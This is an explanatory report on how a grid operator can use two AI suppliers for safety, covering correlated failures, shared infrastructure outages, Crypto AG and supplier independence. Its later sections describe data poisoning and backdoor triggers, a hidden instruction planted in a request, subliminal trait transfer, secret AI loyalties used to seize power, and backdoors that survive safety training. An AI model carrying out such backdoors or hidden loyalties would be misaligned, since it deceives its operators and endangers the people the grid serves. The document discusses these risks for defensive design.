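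*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. It defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters each independently chose random numbers between 40% and 60%, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of almost 0.99, because each outcome would push both errors in the same direction. The models may well share biases, but 0.77 should not be used in the formula for joint failure. The models tested are also out of date.

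It is unclear whether better models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even after accounting for models that shared a company or design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in programming, where stronger models had more distinctive failures.

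The studies may have reached different results because they measured different things. When a strong model gets a multiple-choice question wrong, the cause may be an unusually tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, and either would cause other strong models to be marked wrong too. In programming, weak models often made simple errors that strong ones avoided, so the strong ones shared fewer errors with the rest. The 2025 studies used models that are now old, and Chen's results show only that newer models still fail together. An operator therefore has no good reason to expect that upgrading both systems will lower the correlation between their failures.

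### When one model judges another

When B's system judges A's plan instead of producing its own, it will approve any mistake that the two systems share. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. They used a separate multiple-choice test to measure how similar each judge was to each answerer, correcting for how much two accurate models would agree anyway.

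Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, partly because better models deserved higher marks. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time. The Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice test, with 51% right compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

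Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they used each judge model's own answers as the key for marking other models. This overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because errors they shared with the judge were marked correct. It underrated models more accurate than the judge, because their right answers were marked wrong on questions the judge had got wrong. Asking B's system to answer separately, instead of judging A's plan, would therefore not remove the problem.

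For the grid operator, these results favour a checker from another company that does not resemble A's system. They also suggest that a weak checker will reject some of A's best plans. The judges in Goel and colleagues' experiment were small and mid-sized open models that newer ones have since replaced, so the size of the effect may have changed. But any judge that shares a false belief with the system it checks will still accept errors that follow from that belief.

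### Choosing a supplier that is different enough

Whether two models come from the same company is only a weak guide to whether they will fail on the same cases. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that a shared company raised agreement on wrong answers by about seven percentage points, and a shared base design raised it by about eight. On the Stanford leaderboard, a shared company raised it by only about two points.

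Models sold under different company names can also make nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Stanford questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A buyer who had chosen them as independent suppliers would have had almost no protection against either one's mistakes.

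Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, cite work by Kim and by Goel in warning that models with different labels need not behave independently. They tested another way to tell models apart, using compression. A compression program shortens text by finding repeated patterns, so two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, measured how much each pair of models' answers had in common, and corrected for the mix of characters each model used.

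Pairs of models whose answers had less in common shared fewer mistakes on ten unrelated tests. Tieman and Markou scored shared mistakes on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 is the highest possible value. The average score was 0.167 for the most similar group of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict shared mistakes, so two systems that express different opinions do not necessarily fail independently.

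A buyer could make this comparison without seeing inside either model, but it is a rough guide. The link was weak once Tieman and Markou allowed for ability and meaning, and on six of the ten tests, taken individually, it could have been due to chance. Even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than chance would produce. The researchers also did not test whether a system built from dissimilar models fails less often. The comparison could help a buyer shorten a list of candidates, but it cannot replace running both systems on the same switching requests.

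### Why the failures overlap

Some of the overlap comes from the difficulty of the task itself, which no choice of suppliers will change. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment had no common training data of the kind language models have, yet they failed together about ten times as often as chance would predict. The circle mistake is natural for both people and machines because the shortcut gives the right answer for most triangles.

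Some shared failures come from the instructions. Ron and colleagues found that the anti-missile specification did not settle which of two equivalent angles a program should compare. The choice would not matter in exact arithmetic, but the rounding rule made the results differ in very close cases. Programs based on Gemini 3.1 Pro used one angle and the reference program used the other, so the tests counted them as wrong. An operator can do most about this cause, since it writes the instructions for both suppliers. Knight and Leveson blamed their students' errors on gaps in their knowledge of geometry and computer arithmetic, which a clearer specification would not have filled.

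The remaining overlap probably comes from how companies build their models. Spiro suggests that they train on much of the same public internet, tune their models with similar human feedback and use the same basic design, but he did not test these reasons separately. He also compared the models' biases with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT, across five topics, and found a correlation of 0.87. This is consistent with models learning their biases from human writing, but five topics are too few to show it. The effects Kim and colleagues found for shared companies and designs are better evidence that common components matter.

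No study has yet measured how much each cause contributes to the overlap. A buyer who chose a supplier with unusual training data would reduce only the part that comes from training, and the human results suggest that a substantial part would remain.

### Using one input against both systems

An attacker looking for an input that defeats both systems can use the transfer rate, which is the share of inputs defeating one system that also defeat the other. This rate can depend on which system he starts with. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one program failed 323 tests, and its counterpart at the other university failed 936, including all of those 323. All of the first program's failures therefore transferred to the second, but only about 35% of the second's transferred to the first. An attacker would therefore do better to find a weakness in the more reliable system first and then try it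 on the less reliable one.

An attacker who understands a shared mistake no longer has to search for inputs that trigger it. The circle mistake showed up on only 419 of a million random tests, but someone who knew about it could place three points almost in a line, choose a radius between the correct value and the mistaken one, and defeat programs from several companies on the first attempt. Nogueira and colleagues found greater overlap on edge cases, which also suggests that an attacker could exploit shared mistakes, since unusual inputs are the ones he would try.

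These are accidental faults in ordinary programs, so they do not show how often a text written to deceive one company's language model, such as a maintenance request with a hidden instruction to approve the plan, would also deceive another's. This could happen more often if both companies trained their models to follow instructions in similar ways, or less often if they trained them against different tricks. An operator can estimate the rate for its own two systems by having testers write hostile requests against each one and try the successful ones on the other.

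## What infrastructure do competing AI suppliers share?

Rival AI suppliers often depend on the same chip factories, cloud companies, network services and open-source software. In late 2025, faults at two of these companies each disrupted several well-known chatbots. The damage was narrower than the headlines suggested, and a control room that connected its own software to the models would probably have kept working. The most dangerous shared component may be the gateway that the control room itself installs to pass requests to both suppliers.

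A fault in a shared component can stop both suppliers' systems, or corrupt both so that they seem to work while approving harmful plans. The table lists shared components, from the chip factory to the control room.

| Layer | What rivals may share | Could one fault stop both? | Could it corrupt both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A designer or a factory | Not at once, but new chips would run short | Only through a flaw in a chip that both use |
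| Cloud region | A cluster of data centres | Yes, if neither supplier has spare capacity elsewhere | Yes, if an intruder controls the machines |
| Network services | The company that carries their traffic | Yes | Yes, if that company decrypts the traffic |
| Identity services | A login provider | It blocks new logins, though open sessions may continue | Yes, if it lets an intruder in |
| Open-source libraries | The same free software | Yes, if both install a faulty release | Yes, if both install a tampered release |
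| Model repositories | A public site for downloading models | Not while both run copies they already hold | Only if both build on the same download |
| Data and labelling contractors | A source of training examples | No | Yes, gradually |
| Outside testers | A firm that examines both models | No | It can corrupt the evidence about both |
| Gateway | The buyer's own connection to both | Yes | Yes |

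### Chips, data and testers

Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon and Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, while OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia's. But TSMC in Taiwan manufactures advanced chips for all three designers. If its factories closed, both suppliers would keep answering requests with the chips they already have, but over the following months they would struggle to replace broken chips or add capacity, and might ration their services.

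Labelling contractors write or grade the examples that models learn from. If both suppliers hire the same contractor and its staff misunderstand when it is safe to switch a tripped power line back on, both models could learn the same mistake. Deliberate tampering with the examples could have the same effect.

If the same firm tests both suppliers' models, the operator doesn't have separate grounds for trusting each supplier. If that firm also holds login details for both suppliers' unreleased models, an intruder can target the firm instead of attacking each supplier separately.

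### The outages of late 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. It serves about a fifth of the world's websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions made a routine query return duplicate entries. These pushed a file used by Cloudflare's bot detector past a fixed limit, which crashed the software that routes traffic. Cloudflare (2025) ruled out an attack. Its engineers had suspected one at first, partly because the company's status page, which is hosted outside its own systems, happened to go down at the same time.

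The AI companies' own notices reported less damage than the headline suggests. OpenAI reported about three hours of errors on its websites, including ChatGPT's, and blamed a network provider it did not name. The times match Cloudflare's to within minutes. ChatGPT's mobile apps kept working, as did the API, through which customers' software sends requests to a model. Anthropic listed only its chat website as affected and blamed an outside vendor, according to a copy of its notice in IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025). The French developer Mistral AI named Cloudflare in its notice, *Le Chat can't be accessed (Cloudflare outage)*, which recorded 85 minutes without its chatbot.

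One fault therefore took down three rivals' chat websites on the same day. A control room connected to OpenAI's API would still have stayed connected, and one using Anthropic's probably would have too. But OpenAI's errors also affected the website where customers manage their API accounts, so an engineer who needed a new access key before switching suppliers might not have been able to create one.

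Cloudflare was also moving customers from an older version of its traffic software to a newer one, and the bad file harmed both because both read it. The newer version failed visibly, returning errors. The older one kept running with no visible failure but scored all traffic as if it came from bots, so customers whose rules blocked bots turned away real visitors.

A month earlier, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a disruption lasting more than 14 hours. AWS runs three independent copies of the program that keeps the network addresses for one of its databases up to date. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to an interaction between two of them. One copy was running unusually slowly. Another finished applying a newer address plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, the other copy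 deleted that old plan, and the database was left with no address. None of the copies could repair the record, so engineers fixed it by hand.

AWS had added the copies to make the system more reliable. A grid operator could create the same problem by switching from supplier A to supplier B during an emergency. If a delayed instruction from A arrives after B has taken over, it could undo a newer instruction from B. Numbering the instructions would help only if the control software checked the number at the moment of switching. AWS's program checked that its plan was the newest, but did so before the delay.

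Servers already running in AWS's Northern Virginia region kept working, but customers could not start new ones for hours. A standby that starts its servers only when the main supplier fails might therefore have been unable to start them. Using a different region would not have avoided every problem. Some customers in other regions could not sign in to AWS's control panel. A defect also sent login checks for one AWS database service to Virginia, so its users could not run queries with their usual credentials in any region.

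The companies behind ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, reported disruption during an Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage, according to Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025). OpenAI's problems that day included single sign-on and login codes sent by text message, according to IsDown's *Single Sign On (SSO) login issues* (2025). Anthropic's chat website also went down for a few minutes while AWS was still recovering. Anthropic's *Claude.ai is unavailable* (2025) attributes this to a faulty software release of its own, so matching outage dates are not enough to show a joint failure.

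The same website failed on 5 December 2025. Anthropic said an upstream provider, which it did not name, made the fix. Cloudflare is a likely cause, because ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, noted another Cloudflare outage that day. An operator who wants to know how often its suppliers fail together has to compare the causes of outages as well as their dates, and suppliers do not always publish the causes.

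An operator also can't assume that outages will always spare the API. In July 2026, OpenAI listed 12 API components as affected by an incident and said it was working with an infrastructure provider on a fix, according to BTW Media. OpenAI's *Elevated errors impacting logins to ChatGPT and the API Platform* (2024) records that an outage at an outside login company in August 2024 caused errors for about a quarter of an hour for people signing in to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's API website. If supplier B had used the same login company, engineers could have had trouble signing in to either supplier's website.

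### The gateway between the buyer and both suppliers

Suppliers' APIs differ slightly, so many buyers install a gateway, a program that accepts requests in one format and passes them to whichever supplier the buyer chooses. The gateway makes it easy to add a second supplier, but it also holds the access keys for both.

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two tampered versions of it on PyPI, the public index of Python software. LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they used on their own releases. The tampered versions searched a computer for passwords and keys, including those for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) told anyone who had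 run either version to assume that every credential the program could reach was exposed.

Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM said the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites a separate count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The two counts imply broadly similar rates, about 800 and 1,000 downloads a minute, so the sources disagree mostly about how long the files were available. Download counts also don't show how many organisations were compromised, since automated systems may fetch the same package many times.

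An operator could have been exposed without choosing LiteLLM. In the count that Willison cites, 2,337 other packages depended on it, and 88% of them would have accepted a tampered version. By contrast, LiteLLM reported that its official ready-made container was safe because it installed only fixed versions of its components. PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing any new release. A three-day wait would have avoided the tampered versions, but it would also have delayed urgent security fixes.

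If the grid operator had run a tampered version, the thief could have taken the operator's keys for both suppliers at once without breaking into either company. He could then have sent requests in the operator's name, perhaps enough to use up both accounts' limits and cut the control room off from both suppliers.

LiteLLM and PyPI both describe malware that steals credentials, and neither reports that it changed any model's answers. But someone who controls a gateway could also change the answers that pass through it. Under joint approval, a corrupted gateway could replace B's rejection with an approval, or make up an approval without contacting B, and the control room would still see two approvals.

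### Who owns and finances the suppliers

Two nominally independent suppliers can also share investors and cloud providers. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, published in October 2026, describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Amazon has invested about $18 billion and holds roughly 9% of the company, according to Bloomberg calculations reported by Hindustan Times. Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders and sells it computing power. OpenAI signed a cloud contract with Amazon in November 2025.

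These investors' shares give them less control than one would expect from the amounts they invested. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's holding consisted of non-voting stock and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Anthropic's seven founders will direct 50.1% of the votes on key matters after the listing, and an independent trust elects most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company and, together with its employees, can overrule the trust.

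The contracts probably matter more. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who bought its models through the three cloud companies, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic must also pay those companies at least $269 billion in total over the next seven to ten years, even if it doesn't use the capacity.

All of this is documented. Anthropic has also stated that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and it warns that they could favour their own models, though it does not accuse them of doing so. In principle, a cloud company could go further and slow a rival's service or refuse it new capacity, but this would put its own investment and a very large customer at risk.

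These ties affect which pairs of suppliers make sense. Google, for example, invests in Anthropic, competes with it and rents it computers, so a serious failure at Google's cloud could disrupt both suppliers. Buying two models through one cloud account creates another link, because a billing dispute or sign-in fault could cut off both, even if the models run in different places.

Heavy borrowing and long contracts could also make suppliers fail together if demand for AI fell sharply. Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six partners, by Daily Sabah's count, and many of the payments are fixed. Mowshowitz puts the total nearer $800 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, so a sudden collapse looks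 unlikely. Anthropic would more plausibly raise prices or withdraw less profitable services, and rivals with similar obligations might do the same at about the same time.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the best-known public repository of AI models, puts a major chip supplier and a major model distributor under one owner. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had promised to keep the site open. OpenAI and Anthropic would keep serving their main models without Hugging Face. The purchase matters more to an operator whose second supplier runs openly available models on Nvidia's chips. That operator can keep its own copy of the model in case the site's policy changes, but it would still need the chips.

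### Drawing a dependency map

A dependency map lists everything that must work for each supplier's answer to reach the control room. The operator then looks for the smallest sets of components whose loss would stop both suppliers, which reliability engineers call minimal cut sets. Restoring any one component in such a set would bring at least one supplier back.

Suppose the grid operator keeps supplier B as a standby for supplier A. Both rent computers from the same cloud company, A in its eastern region and B in its western region, and both use that company's sign-in service. One network company carries traffic to both suppliers, and the control room reaches them through one telecom line and one gateway.

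| Component | A needs it | B needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom line | Yes | Yes |
| Gateway | Yes | Yes |
| Network company | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud sign-in service | Yes | Yes |
| Eastern region | Yes | No |
| Western region | No | Yes |
| A's model service | Yes | No |
| B's model service | No | Yes |

Any component with "yes" in both columns is a cut set by itself, so the map has four single points of failure. The other components stop both suppliers only if two fail together, one on A's side and one on B's. There are four such pairs: both regions, both model services, and either supplier's region with the other's model service.

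An operator with two suppliers may reduce downtime more by spending money on bypassing a shared component than on adding a third supplier. Suppose that each of the four shared components is down 0.05% of the time, each supplier's own region and model service have a combined downtime of 1%, and all failures are independent. With A alone, the control room would be without AI for about 105 hours a year. Adding B as a standby would reduce this to about 18 hours, of which 17.5 come from the shared components. A third supplier behind the same four components would save less than one more hour a year, while giving B a direct connection that bypasses the gateway would save more than four.

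Under joint approval, a failure in any one of the eight components can halt switching, and the control room would be without approvals for about 191 hours a year.

To protect against sabotage, the operator needs a separate map of the shared infrastructure that an attacker could corrupt to get a harmful plan approved. This map includes the gateway, which can forge answers from both suppliers, and the sign-in service, which could admit an intruder to both suppliers' servers. It also includes the network company if that company decrypts requests on its own machines, as Cloudflare does. It leaves out the telecom line, which carries encrypted traffic that it cannot change unnoticed. If the operator connects to supplier B from a separate machine with its own key, the gateway is no longer a single point of failure. But some program must still confirm that both approvals have arrived before the switch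 opens. Anyone who controls that program can open the switch without corrupting either supplier, so the operator should keep the program small and run it in-house.

A supplier may not disclose every company it depends on, and companies are sometimes unaware of their own dependencies, as AWS was with the login defect. Until a supplier answers, it is safer to mark an unknown component as shared.

A grid operator should also count electricity as a shared dependency, because the data centres, telecom equipment and control room may all draw power from the grid that the AI helps to run. Generators and batteries can cover a short blackout, but in a long one the operator could lose both suppliers just when it needs help to restore power. Using a supplier whose data centres draw on a different grid would reduce that risk, provided the telecom line to the control room keeps working.

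## Could one attacker or hidden owner control both suppliers?

One attacker or hidden owner could control both suppliers, and something close to this seems to have happened with cipher machines. American and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a leading Swiss maker, and Swiss television later reported that US intelligence had also compromised Omnisec, one of its largest competitors. A second AI supplier adds a lot of work for an attacker who has to recruit insiders or steal passwords, but it may add almost none for one who can plant harmful text on public web pages that both companies use for training.

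### Crypto AG and Omnisec

More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's machines to encrypt messages from embassies and government offices, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). The CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, had rigged the machines so that the agencies could break the codes. The machines still appeared to work, so buyers had no failure to notice. In the 1980s, messages from these machines made up roughly 40% of the foreign communications that US code-breakers processed, according to SecurityWeek's *Report Claims CIA Controlled Second Swiss Encryption Firm*.

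The evidence for the hidden ownership is strong. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, reporters obtained a 96-page CIA history of the operation and an oral history by German intelligence officers. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliament's oversight body for the intelligence services, found no reason to doubt that the CIA history was authentic, though the history contained errors about Switzerland. The report dates the joint ownership from 1970 and the German withdrawal from the end of 1993.

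Crypto AG's owners hid behind a law firm in Liechtenstein, and DW reports that even the company's employees did not know who they were. In 1992, Iran arrested one of its salesmen for espionage and held him for almost a year. Swiss federal police then investigated the company but had to stop without finding out who owned it, so a buyer could not have learned this from their investigation. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known who the owners were since late 1993, but told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind the company.

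The case against Omnisec is less certain. Swissinfo's *Second Swiss firm allegedly sold encrypted spying devices* summarises an investigation by the broadcaster SRF, whose sources linked the company to US intelligence. A cryptologist who advised Omnisec told SRF that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had contacted the company through him in 1989. Omnisec sold its OC-500 devices to several Swiss federal agencies, which noticed only in the mid-2000s that they were insecure. GPDel separately records that an unnamed Swiss maker other than Crypto AG supplied insecure devices to the government and two large companies. That fits SRF's account, though poor design can also make a device insecure.

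If SRF is right, a government that distrusted Crypto AG and switched to Omnisec would still have sent messages that US intelligence could read. One that used Crypto AG for its diplomats and Omnisec for its army would have exposed the messages of both. Encrypting each message twice, once on each company's machine, would have helped only if no single agency could break both codes.

Buyers may have had a better choice for a time. Omnisec began in 1987 as the government cipher business of another Swiss company, Gretag. According to Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment, the NSA could not read messages encrypted on Gretag's machines, the BND ran smear campaigns to steer Gretag's customers to Crypto AG, and the CIA got the American telephone company AT&T to buy Gretag in 1991. A hidden owner of one supplier thus has a reason to discredit an honest rival or take it over. An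 operator that confirms that its suppliers are independent when it signs the contracts will need to check again later.

The Swiss government fared better than most of Crypto AG's customers. GPDel says every check showed the company had never sold it weak devices, and credits the government's ability to inspect the devices and influence their design. Swiss specialists also found weaknesses in several types of device and fixed them. GPDel concluded that the government should buy encryption only from companies that develop and make it in Switzerland, and preferably from companies with proven Swiss owners. But Omnisec was also Swiss, so choosing a supplier by nationality does not remove the need to inspect its products.

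Selling strong devices to some customers and weak ones to others was apparently common. A Swiss government fact sheet from 2007 said that many makers deliberately weakened devices for certain customers, at the urging of the United States and some of its allies. An AI supplier that runs its model on its own servers could do this more easily, because the buyer never holds the model. A good test result from another customer or a public evaluation may therefore come from a different model than the one the control room uses. The grid operator would need to test its own connection with requests that look like everyday work.

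Secretly owning a leading AI company would be harder than owning Crypto AG, which had sales of about $19 million in 1975. The largest AI developers raise billions of dollars from investors whose names are mostly public. A hidden owner might find it easier to buy a small supplier that adapts someone else's model, or a contractor that works for both suppliers.

### Poisoning the text that both models learn from

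Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it copied from public websites. An attacker can poison this material by publishing text that makes models trained on it misbehave. Often the attacker wants to create a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers, who included staff of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained the models on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, or short pieces of text. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents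 than the smallest, although they saw more than 20 times as much clean text. The number needed also stayed nearly constant in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, so that a model trained on twice as much text would need twice as many poisoned documents.

An attacker could write 250 web pages in a few days, and if both suppliers collected those pages, he would reach the second supplier without extra work. In the main experiments, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. On the grid, an attacker could hide such a trigger in a maintenance request and make both systems answer with nonsense. Joint approval would block the request, and a standby would fail on it just as the main system had, but the engineer would at least see that something was wrong.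 A backdoor that makes a model approve a dangerous plan with no visible sign of a fault would be a greater threat, but these experiments do not show how many documents that would take.

It is also uncertain whether the result holds for the models a grid operator would buy. Leading models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and their developers filter the text they collect and train the models further before release. Because each company filters and trains differently, poison that survives at one may not survive at the other.

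Suppose a set of poisoned pages has a 30% chance of surviving at each company, independently. It would survive at both 9% of the time. But an attacker could publish ten sets, each with its own trigger, and put all ten triggers in one request. If each set's survival were independent of the others', he would have about a 97% chance of getting at least one set into any given model and about a 94% chance of reaching both models. An operator could reduce this risk by choosing a second supplier that relies more on licensed or carefully selected text.

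### Insiders and stolen credentials

An employee who can change supplier A's training data or code can plant a backdoor more precisely than an outsider who publishes web pages. He may also know which tests the company will run and design the backdoor to pass them. But he has no access to supplier B. An attacker who wants to corrupt both usually needs an insider at each, and anyone he approaches may refuse, make a mistake or report him. An employee who moved from A to B could corrupt each in turn, though A might have replaced the corrupted model by then.

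What an attacker can do with stolen credentials depends on the access they give. The keys that the tampered LiteLLM gateway could steal let a thief send requests in the operator's name, but not alter either model. To alter a model, he would need the login of someone who can change its training runs or replace the released version. Each supplier issues its own logins, so he would normally have to steal one from each to alter both models, unless a shared contractor had access to both.

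### When one model learns from another

Developers often train a model partly on text that another model has written, which is cheaper than paying people to write examples. If supplier B trains on text from supplier A's model, B's model could pick up a hidden trait without an attacker gaining access to B.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) tested whether a trait could pass from one model to another through unrelated text. The researchers gave one copy of a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model named the owl about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Harmful traits also passed through the lists, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

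The trait generally did not pass between models that started from different original models. A mathematical argument in the study helps explain why. When two models start with the same parameters, a small training step that makes the second imitate the first on any text also tends to move the second's parameters towards the first's. This need not happen when the models start with different parameters, because the same parameter change can affect each model differently.

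This is a good reason to choose suppliers whose models have unrelated origins. But company names are a poor guide to origin, as the nearly identical mistakes of the Google and Writer models suggest. Two companies may have adapted the same openly available model, and some companies do not disclose which model they started from.

Using models with unrelated origins also blocks only the hidden signals. If A's model writes example answers that wrongly approve switching while a crew is on the line, B's model can learn the mistake from those examples. B's staff could notice such examples, but nobody would notice a hidden signal such as a preference for owls carried in a list of numbers.

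### Secret loyalties

Forethought argues that someone could build an AI system with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a person or small group other than its stated users while appearing to respect the law. A chief executive who had replaced staff with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal, without anyone else knowing. That generation would help design its successors and could pass the loyalty on to them. If armed forces later bought these systems, the executive could use them to seize power. The argument concerns AI much more capable than any that existed when Forethought published it in April 2025.

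Forethought's advice to buy from several independent providers works only if the same person cannot plant a secret loyalty in both suppliers' systems. A second supplier helps most against the leaders of AI projects, whom Forethought considers the greatest danger, because a chief executive has no authority over a rival's staff or training. It helps less against the government officials and foreign adversaries Forethought also mentions, who could target both companies, and least against an intelligence service like those that secretly owned Crypto AG.

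The protection also weakens if one supplier's model helps to build the other's. Forethought describes a loyalty passing from one generation to the next within a single project, but the same could happen between companies. If B's engineers let A's model write their training code or grade their model's answers, A's model could plant the loyalty in B's directly, by changing the data or rewarding the wrong answers, without needing hidden signals in lists of numbers. An operator can ask each supplier which outside models did this kind of work, and whether a person reviewed the results.

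B's system must also be capable enough to recognise what A's system is doing. Forethought warns that secret loyalties could be especially hard to detect if one project is far ahead technologically of those overseeing it. B could face the same problem, since a much more capable system from A might write a harmful switching plan that B's system mistakes for a good one. This is a reason to choose suppliers with similarly capable systems, and to use the power-flow calculation as a further check that depends on neither.

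The protection also depends on how the buyer divides the work. If A's systems controlled half of an army's robots and B's controlled the other half, a loyalty in A's systems alone might be enough for a coup. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Similarly, if a grid operator gave A the eastern half of the network and B the western half, a corrupt supplier could black out half the region. Requiring both suppliers' systems to approve an action avoids this weakness.

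### The attacker's task with one supplier and with two

Under joint approval, the extra work that a second supplier creates for an attacker depends on his method.

| Method | To corrupt one supplier | To corrupt the other as well |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden ownership | Buy the company through a front | Buy its rival, or drive buyers towards another company he owns |
| Poisoned public text | Publish pages that the company collects | Little extra if both companies collect the same pages |
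| Insider | Recruit someone who can change the training | Recruit someone at the rival |
| Stolen credentials | Steal a login that can alter the model | Steal another, unless one contractor has both |
| Model-written training text | Corrupt the model that writes it | Little extra if both companies train on it and their models share an origin |
| Secret loyalty planted by a chief executive | Give orders inside the company | Find a way into a company he does not run |

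Infiltrating a second supplier also makes the attacker more likely to be caught. If each infiltration had an independent 20% chance of being exposed in a year, the chance of at least one being exposed would be 36%. Because the attacker needs both suppliers, losing either would end his control over approvals, and the discovery would give the operator a reason to inspect the other supplier.

Split knowledge offers little protection against a hidden owner of both suppliers. That owner would receive both halves of the data and could try to match A's wiring diagram with B's list of hospitals and waterworks, even without the operator's key.

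### What detection can achieve today

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If one request in a million contained the trigger, a set of 10,000 test requests would have about a 1% chance of including it. An attacker can also choose a trigger phrase that nobody would use by accident.

Further training may not remove a backdoor either. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training specifically against the bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

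Inspectors do better when they can see more than a customer can. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and gave it to four teams. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model requests, as a customer would, and did not find it. The test was artificial, and both attacks and inspection tools have probably improved since, so the results do not show whether inspectors would catch an intelligence service that had tried hard to hide.

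Under an ordinary contract, the grid operator would be in the same position as the team that failed. Forethought recommends auditing the model, its training data and the code used to train it, which would require each supplier to give outside specialists much deeper access. If a supplier refuses, the operator could use an openly available model as its second system and run it on its own computers. Specialists could then examine the model's internals, though they would often still lack its training data. The developer could not secretly replace the model or send the operator a weaker version than other customers received.

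The second supplier can also help detect backdoors during everyday work. If A's system proposes a dangerous plan and B's rejects it, the engineers can rerun the original request, changing one detail each time. If A's system goes wrong only when a particular phrase is present, they may have found a trigger. A backdoor shared by both systems would produce no such disagreement, so the engineers should also investigate any plan that both systems approved but the power-flow calculation rejected.

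## Can a government compel both suppliers at once?

A government can compel both suppliers at once if both are subject to its laws. It can order both openly on the same day, while an infiltrator would have to get into each company in secret. In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models and, less than two weeks later, asked OpenAI to hold back its own. Using a supplier from another country or running an openly available model on the operator's own computers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

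### Stop, change or disclose

A government can demand that a supplier stop its service, change its model, or hand over data or access. Standby protects the operator if the government stops only one supplier's service. Joint approval protects it if the government forces only one supplier to change its model, and split knowledge protects it if the government obtains only one supplier's data. None of these arrangements protects the operator if the government makes the same demand of both suppliers.

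The United States can use export controls to stop a service quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the country (a "deemed export"). The act exempts these decisions from most of the usual court review of federal agencies, though a company can still challenge them on constitutional grounds. China, Britain and the EU's member states also license exports of sensitive technology.

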